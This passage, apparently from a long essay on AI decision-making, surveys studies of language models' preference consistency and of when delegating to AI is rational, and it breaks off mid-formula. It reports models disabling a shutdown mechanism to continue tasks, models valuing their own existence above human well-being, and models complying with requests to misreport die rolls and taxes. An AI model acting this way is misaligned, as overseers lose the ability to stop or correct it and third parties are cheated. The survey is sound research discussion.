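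| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, menu of 11 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded version gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The budgets were the same, but GPT-3.5 largely stopped responding to prices, and when it divided money with a stranger it tended to buy more of whatever cost more. Both changes also lowered people's scores, though by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar.

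A high score also doesn't require much thought. A program that always spent half its points on each good would score a perfect 1. GPT-3.5 responded to prices more than such a program would, but its choices implied almost equal weights on the two goods in all four tasks. They gave a stranger's money nearly as much weight as its own, while people put about three-quarters of the weight on themselves. Someone who wanted an agent to look after her savings might prefer a less consistent one that gave more weight to her interests.

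### Do larger models have utility functions?

Many decisions involve outcomes that have no prices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open and five proprietary models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They put the options in both orders and then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

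P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by one unit on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

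The researchers also found that larger models chose more decisively, and they treat this as a sign of completeness. But the prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model had no way to report that it couldn't rank two outcomes. They also combined each model's answers from both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all the outcomes.

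Bini and colleagues found that models' answers have shifted in two different directions as the models have advanced. They asked twelve models 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a coin is due to come up heads. The table shows the number of questions on which most of a model's answers fell into each category, for the largest recent model in each family at the time.

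| Model | Human-like answers on preferences (of 6) | Rational answers on beliefs (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

"Human-like" here means departing from expected utility in the way most people do. Older models departed in this way less often and made more mistakes about probability. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly. Two further experiments showed the same split between preferences and beliefs. Larger models forecast number series more accurately than smaller ones, but were more swayed by how striking the price chart looked when they invested in stocks.

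Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. The test questions are so well known that the training data may include both the usual human answers and the textbook corrections. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. On this evidence, an organisation could end up using a model that forecasts very well but is still averse to losses, as people often are.

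### The effect of reasoning

The models in these studies mostly answered straight away. *Sparks of Rationality*, also from January 2026, compared models that reason in writing before they answer with models that don't, including small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. It tested the four axioms separately:

- Completeness: the researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or changed its answer.
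- Transitivity: they asked for all three comparisons among, for example, telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
- Continuity: they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model switches to the gamble once and never switches back.
- Independence: they mixed the same third gamble into both options and checked whether the preference survived.

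Models committed violations in all four tests, though those that reasoned before answering committed fewer. But the prompt for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise money, so a model could pass them by working out averages. Passing those two tests therefore shows only that a model can follow an objective it is given, not that it has its own.

Some odd patterns also remained when the models reasoned. Unlike the students in the mug experiment, all the models asked less on average to sell an item than they would pay to buy it. A trading agent that does this can easily lose money. If it would pay $8 for a mug and accept $6 for one, anybody can sell it a mug, buy it back and keep $2.

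Most of the models also strongly avoided unknown odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, they nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with 50 balls in an unknown mix. That choice alone isn't irrational, since the second urn might contain fewer red balls. But an agent that believes it does should choose the second urn when the prize is for drawing a black ball. The trials the study describes offered a prize only for red, so they don't test this.

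The models' attitude to risk was also easy to change. When prompted to act as if it were afraid, Qwen3 turned down nearly every gamble, however good. An agent's prompt often includes emails and documents that other people wrote, so people other than its principal may also be able to influence how cautious it is.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models and disputed Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion. They took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The versions for an endangered species, for example, might range from a slight recovery to a complete one. They then had the models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses a modest recovery over a pet parrot, it should also choose a complete recovery over the parrot. The table shows how often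 a model's preference for an outcome never fell as the versions improved.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. When shown two versions side by side, models picked the better one 97% of the time, averaged across all the models tested, so confusion about the ladders can't explain the failures, in which models contradicted their own rankings.

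The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Seven different results in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the lowest scores in the table are far from random. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the parrot would pass, as its preference for the ladder would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this, since its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. It also wrote the ladders, although people and another model checked them.

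The differences between topics matter more for value-laden decisions. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would make them least consistent on the most contentious questions.

### Twelve models choose investments

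Someone who asks an AI agent to invest her savings "sensibly" hasn't said how much risk she will accept, so the agent relies on its own attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default attitude in twelve models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and Ministral 3. The models chose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. They had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

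Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their rankings were also nearly always transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 86%, and the rest scored at least 95%.

But the researchers calculated these scores after averaging over both orders of the options, and order had a large effect. When both options were the same portfolio, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 chose the same letter almost every time. Buchanan and Foster note that this costs the investor nothing, because the portfolio is the same either way. When two portfolios are close but not identical, however, the order could determine which one the client's money goes into, and a client who asks only once gets an answer that isn't averaged over both orders.

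The models did worst at ignoring irrelevant options. The independence of irrelevant alternatives, a separate condition from the independence axiom, requires that adding a third portfolio worse than the other two leave the odds between those two unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds, scores ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. But a change that large may not alter a model's choice if it already strongly favours one portfolio.

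To estimate each model's attitude to risk, the researchers fitted the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, A wins by 4.2 to 2.4. With GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004, B wins by 6.5 to 5.0. A firm that switched to the cheaper model to save money could therefore change its clients' investments without anyone having decided to.

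A principal who owns an open model can also change its default attitude to risk through training. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 towards two values of β, one almost neutral about risk and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both. This result covers only one parameter in one kind of decision.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in these studies. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

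### Stated values and conduct

Nearly all this evidence consists of answers to questions, and the answers had no consequences for anyone. Mazeika and colleagues say that they relied mainly on stated preferences. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that larger models were more rational. But their benchmark includes questionnaires on which models rate their own habits of thought, and these ratings may not match how the models actually choose.

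A model's choice can contradict its stated view even within a single answer. *Sparks of Rationality* reproduces the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model that had to choose between $20 and $30. The model reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. This is only one example, but Andrews describes more systematic evidence about beliefs. In a 2026 study, Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and for decisions that depended on them, and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

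A gap like this is more serious when an agent can do harm. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, yet took that action during a task.

Answering a question about ethics and finishing a task are different activities, and developers may train a model for them on quite different examples. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't prove that the model's conduct shows its true values and its answers are a pretence. But a health insurer that delegates claims would learn more from watching the system handle old claims than from asking whether it values fairness, because the system's conduct is what will affect claimants.

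### Training for consistency

Andrews proposed in 2026 that developers use consistency as a training signal. A program would generate random budgets, the model would allocate them, and training would penalise it by 1 minus the efficiency index. The penalty for the food bank's agent would be 0.05. Nobody has to label the answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the choices are consistent with each other. The program can also describe the same budget in several ways and count any conflicts between the answers, which would detect the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

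A separate penalty for inconsistent beliefs would be the largest sure profit that someone could make by betting against the model, relative to the size of the bets. For example, if a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, then by its own estimates it should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and up to 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay exactly $1, so the seller makes a sure 10 cents. A third check is whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain all of a model's investments.

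Andrews did not train a model this way, but cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. The method would remove some behaviour people may want to keep. Its strictest version penalises a model for avoiding options with unknown odds, which could be sensible caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. Forcing a model to choose and penalising every conflict would also push it towards a complete ranking, which the foundation's trustees might not want.

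A consistent agent has advantages for a principal. Trading partners can't get it to pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with. An auditor who checks a sample of its decisions also learns something about the rest, whereas a sample from an erratic agent may reveal little about what it will do when a request is worded differently. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trust requires both this kind of coherence and values within a range a pluralistic society could accept.

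Passing a GARP test doesn't show that a model's aims are good, which is why Andrews warns about consistent models with terrible aims. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being, and greater consistency would make a model act on such a value more reliably. Less dramatic failures can also be consistent. If the food bank's agent spent its whole budget on beans every week, whatever the prices, it would have an efficiency index of exactly 1 despite never buying any rice.

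## When delegating a decision to an AI is rational

People often delegate decisions to others whose aims differ from their own, because those others know more than they do. An investor may use a financial adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, and a patient may trust a doctor who spends less time on his case than he would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI and ask how closely a system has to share its principal's values before it makes sense to delegate a decision to it.

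### Accuracy, values and reach

In their account, whether it is rational to delegate to an AI depends on three things: how close the AI's beliefs are to the truth (accuracy), how well its utility function matches the principal's (value alignment), and the range of decisions and options open to it, which may be wider than the principal's (reach). The principal is usually unsure about all three, so delegating is a gamble, which she should take if it has a higher expected utility than deciding alone.

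In the simplest case, the AI shares the principal's values but has better evidence. Suppose the world is in state a or state b, and the principal considers them equally likely. One option is worth 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other is worth the reverse. The AI will be 80% sure of a if the true state is a, and 90% sure of b if it is b.

| True state | AI's expected payoff from first option | AI's expected payoff from second option | AI's choice | Actual payoff |
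| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.6 | −0.6 | First | 1 |
| b | −0.8 | 0.8 | Second | 1 |

If the principal decides alone, either option gives her an expected payoff of 0. If she delegates, she gets 1 in both states. She doesn't know in advance what the AI will choose, but she knows its choice will match the true state more reliably than hers would.

### Delegating every decision

It is much harder to justify letting an AI make every decision. Kevin Dorst and colleagues worked out in 2021 what this takes when the two parties share the same values. Write E_P for the principal's expectation and E_A for the AI's. She should be willing to delegate any decision whatever if and only if, for every quantity X and every number t,

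E_P[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Dorst and colleagues say that a person has total trust in an AI if, on learning that the AI expects something to be worth at least t, she would expect it to be worth at least t too.

Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to an AI with different values. Let u be the principal's utility function, v the AI's, and T a full description of what the AI believes and wants. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every possible T and any two acts a and b,

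if E_P[u(a) | T] > E_P[u(b) | T], then E_A[v(a)] > E_A[v(b)].

Herrmann and colleagues use "near-perfect alignment" to mean that the AI must share every preference the principal has once she knows what it believes and wants. She may disagree with it before she learns this.

The condition is so strict because "every decision" includes some that seem designed to make the AI err. In one of their examples, the principal thinks the chance of rain is 50% and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The AI will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks it is badly underconfident, because she believes it always rains when the AI reports 60% and never when it reports 40%. She should let the AI decide whether to buy, because at prices between 40 and 60 cents it will buy only when rain is coming, and at any other price it will do what she would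 have done. At 50 cents, she can expect to earn 25 cents on average by delegating and nothing by deciding alone.

Now suppose someone offers a 90-cent ticket that is valid only when the AI reports 60%. The principal would buy it and make 10 cents every time it was valid. The AI would refuse, because it values the ticket at 60 cents. So she shouldn't delegate this decision, although nothing about the AI has changed. The proof of the theorem works the same way. Wherever the principal and the AI would still disagree, it constructs a choice that matters only in that situation, and she does better by making that choice herself.

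### Delegating one kind of decision

A principal who delegates only tickets on rain never meets the awkward offer. Similarly, an AI that ranks two options wrongly does no harm if nobody ever asks it to choose between them. She can even accept some bad choices, as long as the AI does better on average over the decisions it is likely to face. When both parties would face the same decisions, she should delegate if

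L(AI) ≤ L(principal),

where L is the average loss, by her own standards, from accepting what she should have refused and refusing what she should have accepted.

A hypothetical health insurer is thinking of letting an AI decide claims that its clerks now decide. The insurer considers refusing a valid claim three times as bad as paying an invalid one. The AI treats the two errors as equally bad, so it refuses more doubtful claims than the insurer would like, but it is more accurate than the clerks.

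| Per 1,000 claims | Clerks | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid claims refused | 6 | 8 |
| Invalid claims paid | 14 | 4 |
| Total errors | 20 | 12 |
| Loss if a wrong refusal counts as 3 | 32 | 28 |
| Loss if a wrong refusal counts as 6 | 50 | 52 |

The insurer should delegate if its weight is 3, despite the difference in values, but keep its clerks if its weight is 6. The AI makes the same errors in both cases, and the decision changes when the weight passes 5. The insurer could do better than either option by training the AI to use the insurer's weight, but it would first have to choose one.

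Access to more options can outweigh misaligned values too. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the principal and the agent have the same beliefs and values, and each opens any available box whose average payoff isn't negative. The agent can open two boxes that the principal can't.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average payoff if opened | Who can open it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
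| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Agent only |

If each available box is equally likely to come up, the principal earns 0.67 on average and the agent earns 1.9. She would therefore gain from delegating even if the agent kept 1 for itself each time. Herrmann and colleagues use a slightly different score that also penalises missed gains, and the agent does better on that score too. The principal should delegate even to an agent that is trying to harm her, provided the worst option it can choose is better for her than the best option she can choose herself.

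The same argument can count against delegating. An AI that can manipulate people, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations, may face worse decisions than its principal ever would. A principal can limit this by restricting what the AI can do. Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent acts on other companies' systems through software interfaces, which arguably constrain it more strongly than the law constrains a human agent. Such restrictions would have helped Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a price the airline didn't want to offer.

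A principal who doesn't know an AI's accuracy, values or reach can delegate a few decisions and compare the results with those of her own decisions. When Herrmann and colleagues simulated this, the principal settled on the better policy as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. They recommend this method only for small or repeated decisions, since one bad result could be disastrous when the stakes are high. The method also works only if she can tell which results were better.

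### Where there is a right answer

Medical diagnosis meets that condition, and AI's accuracy advantage there can be very large. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents in working through a case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe how the test works:

1. The system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
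2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second program answers from the full case record, or makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain one.
3. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third program compares it with the known answer and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

General physicians worked on the same cases and could consult reference materials. These are the shares they and the system got right, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*:

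| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system's tests also cost an estimated half to a third as much as the physicians'. In practice, specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison didn't include them. Most of the advantage seems to come from the underlying language models, since GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right by itself. A hospital that had to choose between this system and a lone generalist to find the diagnosis would have a strong case for the system. It wouldn't have to decide how much money a correct diagnosis is worth, because the system was more accurate and its tests cost less.

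Suppose the diagnosis is correct and the patient is 80. An operation would probably give her two more years, but it might leave her unable to live at home. No case record contains the right answer to whether she should have it, so the third program could compare the AI's choice only with somebody's preference. Buchanan and Foster say that no choice is correct in the abstract when ends conflict, and that the principal hands over the authority to choose.

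A more accurate AI would give this patient a more reliable estimate of the two years and of the risk, but it would help her less than it would help the insurer. The insurer has to weigh wrong refusals against wrong payments only because it can't tell which claims are valid. A perfectly accurate AI would make neither error, so their relative weight would no longer matter. The patient would still have to weigh time against independence even if she knew exactly what would happen.

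### A principal without a utility function

The framework assumes that the principal and the AI both maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be intransitive or change with context. They defend the assumption by arguing that an ideal can guide people who fall short of it, and that the ideal case shows the minimum difficulty of the problem. If it is hard to justify delegating everything to a transparent and rational agent, it must be harder with an opaque one.

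The second defence works well for the AI's side of the assumption. An AI with circular preferences can't agree on every choice with a principal who has a consistent ranking, so she would do better to make at least one decision herself.

The defence doesn't cover a principal who lacks a utility function, because every comparison depends on her u. Suppose the insurer's directors would accept any weight between 3 and 6, and delegating is better at one end of that range but worse at the other. The framework then doesn't determine whether they should delegate. The same problem arises if one director is certain that the weight is 3 and another is certain that it is 6. If people's answers vary from day to day, as they did in the kidney surveys, the result may depend on when they are asked.

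A principal with a vague utility function can still sometimes decide whether to delegate. If the directors accepted any weight from 2 to 4, the AI would have the lower loss throughout that range, and they could delegate without settling on a number. The decision depends on the exact weight only when the range includes 5. In that case, a manager who already wants the software can choose 4, and one who doesn't can choose 6, without either contradicting any fact about claims.

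Justifying limited delegation therefore depends more on the assumption than rejecting unlimited delegation does. The principal can reject unlimited delegation by finding only one decision on which she and the AI would disagree, but to justify limited delegation to a misaligned AI, she has to measure what she gains from its accuracy against what she loses because its values differ from hers.

### When an AI should hand a decision back

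An AI can also make some decisions and return others to a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice in the off-switch game, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) retells and revises. The AI's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer by proposing its action to the person, who then either allows it or switches the AI off.

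Suppose a food bank's AI is considering an order worth either 10 or −10 to the food bank. Doing nothing is worth 0. The AI can place the order or ask the manager, who might misjudge the order.

| AI's confidence that the order is good | Act at once | Defer to a manager who is never wrong | Defer to a manager who is wrong 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
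| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

For an AI, deferring to a manager who is never wrong is at least as good as acting on its own. With a fallible manager, the AI should defer only if her chance of being wrong is smaller than its own. It therefore has less reason to defer when it is more certain or thinks she is less rational. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 overestimated people's rationality, which would make an AI defer too readily. An overconfident AI is more worrying, because if it is wrongly certain about what the manager wants, it has no reason to let a fallible person stop it.

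Benavoli and colleagues recast the game so that the AI learns from preferences the person expresses. They prove that if the person is rational only within limits, the AI will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. Standard neural networks aren't enough because they make only a single best prediction. Their running example is an online shop whose AI can refund a customer for a defective product, refuse, or ask for the product back. With only one score for each option, the AI can't tell whether its guess about what the shop wants is uncertain or safe to act on.

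Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the AI has to allow for incomplete preferences. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually cannot say that two answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. For example, a foundation's trustee who finds evening classes and a clinic incomparable might pick each of them half the time. The AI would conclude that she is wrong half the time, so by the rule in the table it would stop asking her and make the foundation's hardest choices itself.

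An AI that recognised the gap in the trustee's preferences would avoid that mistake, but the off-switch game still wouldn't give it a reason to ask her. Deferring is worthwhile in the game because the person knows something the AI doesn't, whereas the trustee has no preference about this choice for the AI to learn. If the AI should still leave the choice to her, the reason must be something else, such as her right to make it.

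People also want an AI to stop when told to, even if it is certain that stopping is a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI had to complete three tasks and learned during the first that it would be shut down when it started the next. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most models resisted more often when the researchers put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's requests.

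Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. This breaks the continuity axiom, under which a large enough chance of a better outcome makes up for a small chance of a much worse one. An AI that took the priority literally would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely.

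### What people ask AI agents to do

The framework and the off-switch game both treat the principal's values as fixed before she delegates. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that how people delegate can change what they ask for.

In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, whether or not the report was true. The rolls totalled 35 out of a possible 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

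| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| A program followed a rule they wrote for each number | About 75% |
| A program learned from examples they chose | About 50% |
| A program followed a dial they set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let participants in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program instead of having to write a rule that a 2 should become a 6.

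The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when they used the reported totals instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The stakes were tiny, though, and organisations have auditors and reputations to worry about. Even so, the result is a reason for insurers to be careful about giving an AI a target for total payouts, because the managers who set the target never have to tell anyone to refuse a valid claim.

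It also complicates the idea of aligning an AI with a principal's values. The groups were assigned at random, so they probably had much the same values to begin with. Yet an AI would conclude that people cared about honesty if it inferred their values from their own reports, and about money if it inferred them from the dial.

Two further experiments compared human and AI agents that received written instructions. In the first, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the die rolls, and 975 others acted as agents and were paid to comply. The AI agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024. The instructions written for machines didn't request significantly more cheating than those written for people. But when told to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%.

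The second used a tax task, in which participants earned money and had to declare it, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals intended machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). The AI models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money.

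Warnings generally reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat. But in the die-roll task, every model except GPT-4 still complied more often than not after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, such a reminder at the end of the user's instructions made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in the task at hand and came at the end of the user's instructions. Somebody would have to write such a ban for every new task, and a principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

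Herrmann and colleagues' framework counts only what the principal wants and leaves out the Red Cross, so by its standard the obedient models were the better agents. Some employees refuse instructions, which gives an organisation a check it doesn't have to pay for. The organisation may therefore lose this check if it replaces staff with AI agents.

Most instructions are incomplete rather than dishonest. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who asks an AI agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with some beach time and some "cool experiences". She hasn't said how much she would pay for a better hotel, or whether she would risk a tight connection to save money. Buchanan and Foster argue that no principal can specify her preferences for every decision an agent might meet, and models differ in how willing they are to take risks when filling the gaps.

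In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra studied how much people's instructions to AI agents matter. In an experimental market, people wrote instructions for agents that then bargained for them as buyers or sellers. They found that outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves in the same market.

*Agentic Interactions* also matched the same agents with different opponents. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The agents had no information about their principals' gender or personality, yet both helped predict how well the agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining between people. People also differed in what the paper calls "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI so that it pursues their objective. The same model may therefore be aligned enough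 for one principal but not for another, and people who write poor instructions could end up with worse deals. The paper calls the general danger "specification hazard".

A principal can reduce this danger by keeping the final decision. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisers, coaches and delegates in bargaining games. People preferred the advisers, but groups gained most when delegates were available, so keeping the final decision may reduce a group's gains.

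Another approach is to have the AI ask more questions first. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then traded for them, with a budget of $100 each, and the employees exchanged the goods. An interview can easily cover the price of a second-hand bicycle, but it is less likely to reveal how an insurer's directors would weigh wrongly refusing a claim against wrongly paying one, because the directors may not know until a case forces them to decide.

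## What delegation does to judgment within organisations

An insurer's directors may discover what they value only when they have to decide a difficult claim. If software settles those claims, the directors may never find out. Some management writers are more hopeful and expect AI to remove the limits on information and computation that Herbert Simon described. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of bounded rationality*, Shick, Johnson and Fan (2023) ask whether AI will let leaders make fully rational decisions, and answer that it should at least help, because it can collect and analyse data and suggest alternatives.

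More computing power could help the airline whose pricing algorithm priced each flight in isolation. But the insurer's directors can't use a faster search to determine how much weight to give a wrong refusal.

### Calculation and judgment

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two ways an organisation can be rational. It is formally rational if it calculates carefully and applies the same rules to every case, and substantively rational if its results serve the values it is meant to serve. A claims department that processed every claim by the same rules, at the lowest possible cost, would be formally rational. If it still left seriously ill people without treatment, anyone who thinks an insurer exists to pay for treatment would call it substantively irrational.

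In *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020) call algorithms "supercarriers" of formal rationality. The title refers to a 1909 story by E. M. Forster, in which people depend on a machine they no longer understand. Learning algorithms improve with use and process enormous amounts of data, often in ways that their own programmers can't follow. A value can enter such a system only after somebody has put it in a form the system can calculate. The people who apply the results then lose the chance to weigh that value for themselves.

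Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, develop the worry by distinguishing reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation towards a goal set beforehand. Judgment means working out what would improve a particular situation, including which values are at stake, and it takes imagination and empathy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they say, some governments kept questioning their data and weighing the social harm of each measure, while others set policy by the infection rate and hospital capacity.

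Although judgment can make use of reckoning, reckoning has no room for judgment, so Moser and colleagues fear that an organisation that tries to build judgment into software will end up with reckoning alone. They also think routine decisions gradually change what people consider right. For example, children who talk to digital assistants have learned to give orders in a tone their parents find rude, and people who wear fitness trackers may come to think of health as a set of numbers.

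These examples show that technology changes habits, but they don't show that it makes an organisation's decisions worse. Moser and colleagues, who wrote before the release of ChatGPT, also argue that an algorithm needs morality to be the same at all times and places. That doesn't follow from the fact that it calculates. A hospital could revise its algorithm's target every year as its views changed, and a language model can raise considerations that nobody listed in advance.

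### An argument about organisations

Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, published in 2026, makes a claim that is easier to test. He argues that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even when it improves the predictions behind them. By rationality he means more than finding the best way to reach a goal. It includes noticing when the usual categories don't fit a case, and asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. He describes four mechanisms that erode these abilities:

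- Organisations optimise proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for their goals.
- Staff defer to automated advice.
- Data leave out the context of individual cases.
- People stop questioning the organisation's goals.

In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all four occur but objects to the standard of comparison. Organisations run entirely by people also chase crude targets, force cases into categories and suppress doubt. The fair comparison is with a real organisation that doesn't use AI, and Przegalinska considers the evidence on that mixed.

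Przegalinska also complains that Jemielniak does not say who holds the "widespread faith" in AI's rationality, and that the scholars he cites had already rejected it. Jemielniak's position is easier to defend here, because Shick and colleagues come close to stating that faith outright, as do the software advertisements that Meyer and Werner collected.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A food bank aims to reduce hunger, which is much harder to measure than the number of parcels it hands out. If managers reward staff for the number of parcels, staff can meet the target by making each one smaller. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

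A proxy can mislead even if nobody games it. Suppose each case has a score P = G + E, where G is what the organisation cares about and E is error. If G and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

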